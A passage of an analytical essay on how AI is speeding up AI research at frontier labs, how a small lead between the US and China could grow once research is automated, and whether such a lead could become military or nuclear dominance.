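Anthropic's employees give estimates of similar size. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. In March, Anthropic had polled 130 people on its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

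There are good reasons to discount such answers. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff in May and found it weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and previous research had shown that people struggle to judge how much AI helps them. The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research explains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fourfold boost to labour would help Anthropic as much as having its technical staff work four times as fast without any AI, including when they are thinking or in meetings. Redwood considered a boost that large very unlikely for the models of the time.

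The amount of code is a less subjective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the new code. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. An analysis by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) finds that, under several standard economic models, eight times as much code makes researchers more than twice as productive. This assumes that each line is as useful as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

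METR has also run a randomised experiment, which avoids self-assessment. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours to make the same script run faster. The script was for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

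The experiment compared two AI models, so the total benefit over working without AI could be much larger. It was also a pilot on a single task with a clear measure of success, and researchers do plenty of work that is harder to score. The method is still promising because an evaluator could repeat it with each new model and see whether the improvement between generations is growing.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

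Later in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in 2022. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki wanted developers to compare themselves on this measure and base shared safety standards on it. Publishing the losses gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as accepting this disadvantage because the matter was urgent.

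Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the losses of 13 models on the same unseen portion of OpenAI's code. The loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 per cent a year before the bend and 17 per cent a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the size of its training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

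The bend shows that OpenAI's pretraining suddenly improved, but not that AI caused the improvement. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the online forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model, known as Spud, that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then quickly use the computing power it had built up in the meantime. On this view, the steep section of the line mostly reflects delayed human research. That seems a reasonable default explanation until OpenAI releases data that would rule it out. Pachocki himself says a burst of AI-assisted breakthroughs in training methods may still be to come, perhaps as early as 2027.

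Loss also doesn't fully measure what a finished model can do. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to solve problems and carry out tasks, and the published loss leaves this stage out. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two older OpenAI models with roughly equal losses. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, a difference largely due to reinforcement learning.

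In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend, but broader indexes of capability did not. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll, reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until somebody resolves the mismatch, a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss is poor evidence of a sevenfold change in the pace of research.

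Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve as well, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concerns, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, so a limit on loss alone might leave much of the feedback loop running.

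### What AI does well in research, and what it does badly

Company-wide figures do not show which research tasks AI has taken over. Anthropic's tests of separate tasks give a better idea.

AI is strongest where someone else has set the goal and a computer can measure success. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

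Anthropic has also let its agents run a longer project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and how to score it. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

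AI is also getting better at choosing the next step in an investigation, which requires more judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, then asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated the model's choice above the researcher's in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. The test favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, but the improvement over five months is still informative.

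Claude has also become better at loosely defined engineering problems. In May 2026 it succeeded in 76 per cent of Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. A copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, so these rates may be somewhat too high. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days.

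AI is much weaker at deciding what is worth doing. Anthropic reports that Claude is still far behind people at choosing goals in both engineering and research. Consistent with this, METR concludes that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

These weaknesses and the successes both fit Cunningham and Shetty's expectation that agents would do best where cheap trials quickly show what works. Making a program faster is that kind of task, because a timer immediately shows whether a change helped. There is no such immediate test of whether a research question was worth asking or whether a surprising result can be trusted.

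A company can work much faster with AI even if the AI is bad at choosing goals. Anthropic points out that ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's frontier models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI is good at this kind of work. If people supply the occasional new idea and judge the results, the company as a whole can still move perhaps twice as fast.

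The boundary is also moving quickly. Before February 2025 Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's new code, and the test with the research detours suggests that its judgement about what to try next is also improving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that the change is getting harder to measure.

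### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasts of when AI will do all AI research differ by several years. The AI commentator Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation that Claude would be leading the company's research by the middle of 2027 and could be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Jack Clark of Anthropic has put the chance of fully autonomous self-improvement before the end of 2028 at around 60 per cent. According to the newsletter Natural 20, a METR forecasting model from early 2026 predicted that AI would automate 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032.

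The earlier dates assume that progress on the remaining tasks will look like progress on the ones AI has already taken over. But progress in coding and running experiments may not predict progress in choosing research goals, where Claude still lags well behind people. The weakness of the 2032 forecast is that it predates most of this year's evidence. Many forecasters had also expected a smaller speedup. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, well below METR's central estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

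AI's acceleration of research could compound if better models speed up researchers, who then build better models sooner. Cotra's simplest extrapolation of this process reaches superintelligence within a year, though Cotra calls it naive. It also depends heavily on AI having caused the doubling. If the doubling came mostly from Anthropic catching up with a training method that OpenAI already had, there is much less AI-driven acceleration to compound.

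Dates like these would be easier to test if companies regularly published how much of their research AI performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring this, as well as how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. The share of research that still needs people is more useful for the deterrence argument than a benchmark score, because a recursion begins when that share reaches zero.

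People at Anthropic still choose the research problems and judge the results. The evidence therefore supports the argument's first premise, that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but the fully automated recursion that proponents want to deter remains a forecast. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is lower than full automation, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it. A state that threatened to respond only to full automation would have had no reason to act in 2026, even as one company's pace of progress roughly doubled.

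## How a small lead could grow once research is automated

Suppose two AI projects are six months apart and both improve at the ordinary human pace. The leader then fully automates its research and moves ten times as fast, which is the speedup in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Its rival needs another six months to reach full automation. In that time the leader makes progress that would have taken five years at the earlier pace, so its lead grows from six months to five years of ordinary progress. After that, both projects move ten times as fast and the lead stops growing.

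| Months since the leader automated | Leader's progress, in months at the earlier pace | Rival's progress | Capability gap | Calendar lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 6 months |
| 3 | 30 | −3 | 33 | 6 months |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 6 months |
| 12 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 6 months |

The rival still reaches each level of capability six months after the leader, but the capability gap grows tenfold because ten times as much progress now fits into six months. A recursion therefore makes a six-month lead worth more, but the leader gains a lasting advantage only if it can use that time to do something its rival cannot undo.

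The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of how large these gaps are in terms of capability. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, six months of progress adds 7 points, about the difference in December 2025 between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released ten days earlier. Sixty months would add 70 points, more than two and a half times the difference between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

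The gap grows in proportion to the speedup. Hendrycks and Khoja quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the possibility of doing a decade of research in a year or even a month. At a decade per month, research would move 120 times faster, and a six-month lead would equal 60 years of ordinary progress.

A rival can shrink the gap by speeding up before it reaches full automation. If partial automation lets it work twice as fast, it makes the missing six months of progress in three, and the gap when it reaches full automation is 30 months instead of 60. But partial automation would probably have helped the leader too. If both had been working at double speed beforehand, a six-month lead would have been worth 12 months of progress. The rival would again need six months to make that progress, and the gap when it reached full automation would again be 60 months.

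### The objection that the US and China are only months apart

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would let one country dominate the world. Domination would require a large gap in power between the leading state and everyone else, and they see reasons to expect no such gap. Capabilities might keep improving gradually, without a sudden jump. Between 2022 and 2025 the United States stayed ahead, but progress came at a manageable pace and China was only about six months behind. China could also steal American models, which would keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind.

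Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would break this pattern. They cite Amodei's view that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage" because AI systems "can eventually help make even smarter AI systems".

The worked example supports Hendrycks and Khoja on one point: a six-month lead does not limit the gap in capability, which also depends on the speed of research. A reader defending the deterrence proposal in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's essay similarly argued that a small gap in time may still become a large gap in capabilities if development accelerates.

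A small lead can also grow without a sudden jump in the pace of research. If the leader speeds up gradually and the rival follows the same path six months later, the gap at any moment equals the leader's progress over the past six months, so it grows smoothly as the leader's pace rises. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month lead already equals about a year of progress at the old pace.

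Amodei's claim that the advantage would be durable needs more support. In the example, the rival automates its research on schedule and then matches the leader's speed. It remains 60 months of progress behind, but it has everything the leader had six months earlier, including any weapons and defences the leader's AI had invented by then. The advantage lasts only if the leader keeps accelerating, has more chips, or uses its six months to stop the rival from catching up. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not say which of these would sustain the lasting first-mover advantage it describes.

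### How far apart the two countries are

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. More recent estimates vary with the model and the test.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) found it about eight months behind the American frontier, although DeepSeek's own results suggested about two. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, some of which are not public. In mathematics, where the best models get nearly everything right, DeepSeek was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scoring 97 per cent on one contest to GPT-5.5's 100. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78.

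In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and the gap seemed to close. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. According to Fortune (2026), many observers, including Amodei, had expected a Chinese laboratory to need at least another six months to come so close.

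Other tests gave less dramatic results. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 put K3 only about a month and a half behind the US frontier on an index that heavily weights short coding problems and agent tasks. On Epoch AI's broader index, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government testing institutes, K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks.

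Some popular comparisons measure the gap in performance, not in time. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute at Stanford University, cites ratings based on which of two answers people prefer. In March, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and Alibaba's 1,449. If the ratings work as they do in chess, people would choose Anthropic's answer about 58 per cent of the time. Differences this small can coexist with a lag of many months, especially on hard tasks that few users try.

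By late November the gap may have been widening again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a news analysis for Tom's Hardware, warned that it could reach nine months, partly because of American export controls on chips. The worked example's assumption of six months is therefore reasonable, and Wildeford and Delaney's estimate has held up well.

But this kind of estimate would not reveal a recursion. Scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap, how long ago the leader had the capabilities the rival has today, from a forward-looking gap, how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present level. Most published figures give the backward-looking gap because it doesn't require a forecast. In the worked example, the backward-looking gap stays at six months from the day the leader automates until the rival does too. An analyst who tracked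 only this number would see nothing unusual while the capability gap grew from six months of progress to 60.

The forward-looking gap depends on what the rival does next. At month six of the example, a rival that automates on schedule needs six more months to reach the leader's present level, while one that never automates needs 60. For real models, scaling01 estimated in July that the leading Chinese laboratories would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview almost nine months after its April launch, well above the backward-looking gap of about five months.

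There may already be a small sign that a lead is becoming more valuable. Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and most of which are Chinese, had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months and 8 points in score. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, an 8-point lead would have taken almost seven months to build. A single large release could produce this result, because scores jump when new models come out. Even so, the ratio of seven months to four is close to METR's estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up.

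### Theft, distillation and leaks

A rival can quickly narrow the gap by stealing the leader's model. A trained model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, so a thief who copies the file has the model. Suppose that in month five of the example, when the leader has made 50 months of progress, the rival steals the leader's best model and needs a month to get it running. By then the leader is at 60 and the rival at 50, so the gap is 10 months of progress instead of 60. If the rival can repeat the theft whenever the leader improves, its calendar lag shrinks to the time it takes to steal a model and get it running.

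Wildeford and Delaney thought that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, though AI might change this by strengthening either attackers or defenders. Lax security at the laboratories helps Hendrycks and Khoja's case for sabotage, but it weakens their claim that a recursion would leave rivals far behind, because a leader whose models leak every month might never get 60 months ahead.

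The reader who defended the proposal also answered this objection by counting theft as a form of sabotage, since it reduces the gap between states. That makes sense if the danger is domination, but theft makes matters worse if the danger is that the AI escapes human control, because it leaves two states running a recursion instead of one.

For the same reason, better security at an American laboratory would protect its lead but also give China more reason to disable its datacentres. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later essay that collects arguments on both sides, gives one reason why China might not attack American AI projects, which is that it trusts itself to follow closely. China could do so if progress is fairly slow, or if it can keep stealing model weights deep into an intelligence explosion, which better security would prevent.

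Stolen weights also leave out much of a research programme, including the staff's experience, the results of unfinished experiments and the software for training the next model. These gaps matter less once the stolen model is an excellent AI researcher, because it can help rebuild what is missing.

Distillation is a slower way to catch up, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers or uses the stronger model to grade its model's work. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. Anthropic has also traced several distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories. Nobody outside those laboratories knows how much they gained. Scaling01 calculates that the fastest Chinese laboratories have improved more quickly than American ones since about the autumn of 2025, despite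 having fewer chips, and lists distillation as one possible reason. But following is also easier than leading, because the leader has already shown which directions work. Looking only at the two fastest Chinese laboratories also makes the trend seem stronger.

Distillation requires access to the stronger model, and a company in the middle of a recursion might not offer any. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company did not release Fable 5, a public model of similar ability, until 9 June, three and a half months later. A delay that long puts a distiller three and a half months of progress behind at the ordinary pace, and 35 months behind if research moves ten times as fast. If the leader in the example released nothing for six months, its rival would be copying a model 60 months of progress out of date.

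Current catch-up rates are therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a recursion. The United States and China have stayed close while American companies sold access to nearly their best models and their researchers published, talked and changed jobs. Some of the leaks that Hanson counted on would continue during a recursion, but the AI systems doing the research would not move to competitors, and ideas that took months to spread would arrive too late to matter much.

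### Unequal chips and fading returns

The example assumes that the rival eventually progresses as fast as the leader. It might not, because automated researchers need chips both to operate and to run experiments. One argument Delaney lists is that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States.

Suppose the rival has an eighth of the leader's chips and so can run an eighth as many AI researchers. The tenfold illustration in *Superintelligence Strategy* implies that research speed rises with something like the cube root of the workforce, so the rival's research would go half as fast. Once both had automated, the leader would work at ten times the earlier pace and the rival at five. The leader would still be 60 months of progress ahead when the rival automated, but the gap would grow to 90 months half a year later and 120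 after a full year. The lead in calendar time would also grow, from six months to twelve, because the leader would reach 60 months of progress in month six and the rival in month 18.

This is the strongest case for Amodei's claim that a temporary lead could become durable. The leader keeps its advantage because it has more chips, and automation makes those chips more useful for research. If research speed rose in direct proportion to the number of chips, the rival would barely exceed the earlier human pace, and the gap would widen almost as fast as if the rival had never automated.

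Evidence about the value of chips is mixed. Days before K3 appeared, the research firm SemiAnalysis described Chinese laboratories as "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", The Decoder reports. K3, from a company with roughly 300 employees, then came close to the frontier. According to Epoch AI's data, training Grok 4, an American model from July 2025, took an estimated 120 times as much computing power as training Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released four months later. Grok 4 scored only about two points higher. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, but even if it is far off, Grok 4 would still have used much more computing power while being only slightly more capable.

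These examples show that a follower can match a slightly older model with far fewer chips, but not that it could run a recursion at the same speed. Matching a known result takes one good training run, whereas an automated laboratory needs chips every day for its AI researchers and their experiments. Scaling01 similarly argues that in a race or a war, a country with a million of the newest chips could run more copies of its models, and run them faster, than a country with older chips. However, K3 is useful to Chinese researchers trying to catch up, because it matches the best American public model at writing the low-level code that makes experiments run efficiently.

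Diminishing returns to research would help the rival. Suppose the first 60 months of progress come at ten times the earlier pace, but ideas then become much harder to find and the speedup drops to two. The leader reaches 60 months of progress in month six and then slows down. The rival starts from zero that same month and makes the same progress at the same tenfold pace. By month 12 the rival is at 60 and the leader is only at 72, so the gap has shrunk from 60 months of progress to 12, even though the rival is still six calendar months behind.

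If the leader instead doubled its speed to 20 times in the second half of the year, it would be at 180 in month 12, with the rival at 60 and the gap at 120. Whether the gap keeps growing after both sides have automated therefore depends on whether the loop speeds up or fades, which depends on the return to research, r. The gap on the day the rival automates depends mainly on the initial speedup. A rival that expects the loop to fade can hope to catch up later if it keeps its independence and its datacentres through the first six months.

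### The incentive to start first

A government that expects to fall 60 months behind has a reason to start recursive self-improvement itself, even if it fears the result. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses this as a game between two players, who could be companies or countries. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, wrote it after an October event where attendees debated when recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. Some compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, and others objected.

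In the game, each player decides whether to start a recursion. Starting one is worth 1 to the player who does it and nothing to the other. It also causes an expected damage d to both players, because an AI that escapes control endangers everyone. (Conitzer writes r for this damage, which is unrelated to the return to research.) In the simplest version the damage adds up, so two recursions cause twice the expected damage of one. The table gives the payoffs to one of the players.

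| Expected damage d | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, adds up | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75, adds up | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 1.5, adds up | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1.5, does not add up | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When d is 0.25, both players should start, and both benefit. When d is 0.75, they face a prisoner's dilemma: each gains by starting whatever the other does, but both end up with −0.5 when they could have had 0. When d is 1.5 and the damage adds up, starting is a mistake whatever the rival does. On these assumptions, people who consider a recursion extremely dangerous cannot explain the race as a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who shared their view would stay out.

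The last row assumes that recursions are either always disastrous or always safe, so a second one adds no risk. If the rival has already started, a player might as well start too and get the benefit. If the rival has not started, both do best to stay out. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be highly flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but once one does, the other gains nothing by holding back. He thinks both could end up lighting candles out of habit, if they had always burned tiny ones and the shops suddenly sold only large ones.

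Conitzer's payoffs leave out the advantage of being far ahead. Suppose that starting alone brings an extra benefit of 1 through dominance, and that staying out while the rival starts costs an extra 1. With d at 1.5 and damage that adds up, starting alone is worth 0.5, staying out while the rival starts is worth −2.5, and both starting is still worth −2. Each player then does better by starting, whatever the other does, so fear of a growing gap turns a game in which nobody should start into a prisoner's dilemma. Deterrence by sabotage would reduce the payoff from starting alone, because a state that loses its datacentres gets neither the benefit of the recursion nor the dominance.

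Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. Racing is most likely to be the only stable outcome when the two are nearly level, because each then has a good chance of winning by cutting corners. Wildeford and Delaney observe that the United States and China are only months apart, and on this model that is when both are most tempted to race.

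Roussel and colleagues also find that the smaller the advantage from winning, the less fear it takes to make pausing rational. Leaks and easy catch-up could therefore encourage restraint. In another of their scenarios, a leader far enough ahead prefers to pause while the weaker state races to overtake it. In the worked example, a leader that paused for six months just before automation would lose its whole lead.

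To remove the advantage of being first, the programmer Jeremy Howard suggested in June that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else gets access to it (quoted in Willison, 2026). He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition and no laboratory would gain a dangerous amount of power. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its own best model for frontier research and obstructing others who tried to do the same. Howard would rather make recursive self-improvement as widely available as possible than slow it, but he said a company that claims to want a slowdown should begin by restricting itself.

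In the worked example, the rule would take effect on the day the leader gets a model that can do all its research. The leader stops and shares the model, and the rival uses it to work at ten times the earlier pace, making up its six months of missing progress in about 18 days. The rival can then go on to build a better model and take the lead. At that point it has to stop and share, and the former leader can use the new model to overtake it. The two could keep overtaking each other at close to machine speed.

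Howard's rule would therefore do far more to prevent domination than to slow AI down. It would also need to bind laboratories in every country, because a Chinese company that accepted an American model and then refused to share its successor would gain the lead the rule is meant to prevent. If the damage from separate recursions adds up, as in most of Conitzer's examples, giving every laboratory an automated researcher would also increase the risk of losing control of one.

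## Whether a lead in AI becomes military dominance

A lead equal to 60 months of progress threatens a rival only if the leader can turn it into power that the rival cannot resist. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this to happen because superintelligence would speed up military innovation of every kind. Its owner could keep fielding new weapons before anyone else had learned to counter the previous ones.

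The paper distinguishes two degrees of dominance. "Subnuclear dominance" is superiority in everything short of nuclear war, for example through a highly destructive cyberweapon. A state with this advantage could do its rival great harm but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A strategic monopoly extends to nuclear-armed rivals too. The leader might achieve it by making the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide, and by tracking mobile missile launchers on land.

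### What nuclear weapons still protect

Political scientist James Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to remove that fear. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, points to North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not enabled it to stop the North Korean weapons programme.

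Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, as it usually does when its own survival is at stake. It could still do so if AI made the stronger state's economy many times larger.

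Military dominance below the nuclear level would still matter in disputes over less vital interests. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that once several states have the technology, it will favour defenders, because attackers must cross open ground. He sees more danger if only one side could clear its own networks of intruders while shutting down its rival's communications and targeting.

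These are good reasons to worry about a rival's lead, but they don't threaten a nuclear-armed state's survival. The deterrence argument can show such a threat only if a strategic monopoly is a real possibility.

### From a design to a weapon in service

If an automated laboratory designs a satellite system that can find submarines, its government still has to test, build and launch the system, and train a navy to act on the results. The table gives rough judgements of how long each step would take for new hardware on a large scale.

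| Step | What AI could speed up | What stays physical or depends on people | Likely length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Most engineering and software work | Collecting measurements that nobody has yet | Weeks to months |
| Testing | Simulations and analysis of results | Flights, sea trials and checks on components | Months to years |
| Manufacture | Factory planning and quality control | Building factories, obtaining materials, making each unit | Years |
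| Deployment | Scheduling and routing | Launching satellites, placing sensors at sea | Years |
| Training of forces | Simulated exercises, drafting of plans | Real exercises, new doctrine, agreement between services | Months to years |

Even people who disagree about the outcome expect the process to take years. Karl Mueller of RAND, who also contributed a chapter to the collection, assumes that armed forces would need more than a few years to integrate advanced AI widely. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, believes that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, but in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) he expects the necessary fall in military costs to come by the mid-2030s.

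Physical delays slow both sides, so they don't cancel a lead, but they give the rival time to respond. Suppose a rival reaches each level of AI six months after the leader, and a satellite system takes four years to build. If both build at the same pace, the leader has the system to itself for six months. But by month six of construction, the rival has AI good enough to understand the threat, and it has three and a half years to prepare while it watches the satellites go up. Decoys and extra launchers would probably take less time than that.

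Cyberweapons avoid most of these delays. Pimpale points out in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that they need only a computer, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium. A leading state could develop a cyberweapon and use it within six months, before its rival had AI good enough to find and repair the flaws it exploits. A short lead is therefore much more likely to produce subnuclear dominance than a strategic monopoly. If the leader had enough extra chips to stretch its lead to several years, new military hardware could matter too.

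The state with the best AI may not be the best at using it. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains will go to the state that makes its defence industry far more efficient, which depends heavily on politics and organisation. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States win the AI race if China expected to use the technology better. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* argues more generally that winning the race guarantees no military benefit unless the winner has a plan for turning its advantage into results.

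### What it would take to disarm a nuclear state

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that a state would struggle to take this ability away from a rival, even with AI, and explained their reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, cut the communications its leaders need to order a launch, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

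Submarines are probably the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies depend mostly on low-frequency sound, and modern submarines are quiet enough that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and the defender can jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. If submarines did become easy to find at sea, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, a suggestion that Fearon credits to a colleague.

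Missile launchers on trucks, which Russia and China use, are more vulnerable to AI. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI could search this material quickly and greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to bombard. But the defender can cheaply hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, and move the real ones at night or under cloud.

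Cutting off a rival's leaders might not prevent retaliation. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 components, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union had a system designed to trigger retaliation automatically if its leadership was gone. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems, and the hardest to assess.

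Missile defence has less than 30 minutes to tell warheads from cheap decoys and hit the warheads, which travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a range of thousands of miles, and a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities.

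The attacker has to overcome nearly all of these obstacles at the same time. If it has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers and submarines, and each attempt is independent, its chance of destroying all of them is 37 per cent. One surviving submarine may carry up to 200 warheads.

Nobody can rehearse such an attack, either. A trial run against a rival's real submarines or command network could look like the start of a war, and the accuracy of a simulation depends on how much the attacker knows about systems its rival keeps secret. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligence could give a leader a reliable estimate of the chance of success. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The difficulty of testing an attack may be the most durable objection, because it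 would still apply if AI solved many of the engineering problems.

Drawing on this work, Patell and Guest (2026) conclude in *Demonstrating Restraint* that it is far from clear whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. Such an advantage would require "a battery of demanding technical conditions", because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. Their definition also requires the leader to sustain its advantage indefinitely.

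### Could cheaper weapons or a faster pace change the answer?

Pimpale replies that disarming a nuclear state has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make it affordable. Satellites with radar and lasers could look for submarines, underwater drones could follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down the missiles that survived a first strike. Missile defence and a first strike also complement each other, since a state with good defences doesn't have to destroy every launcher.

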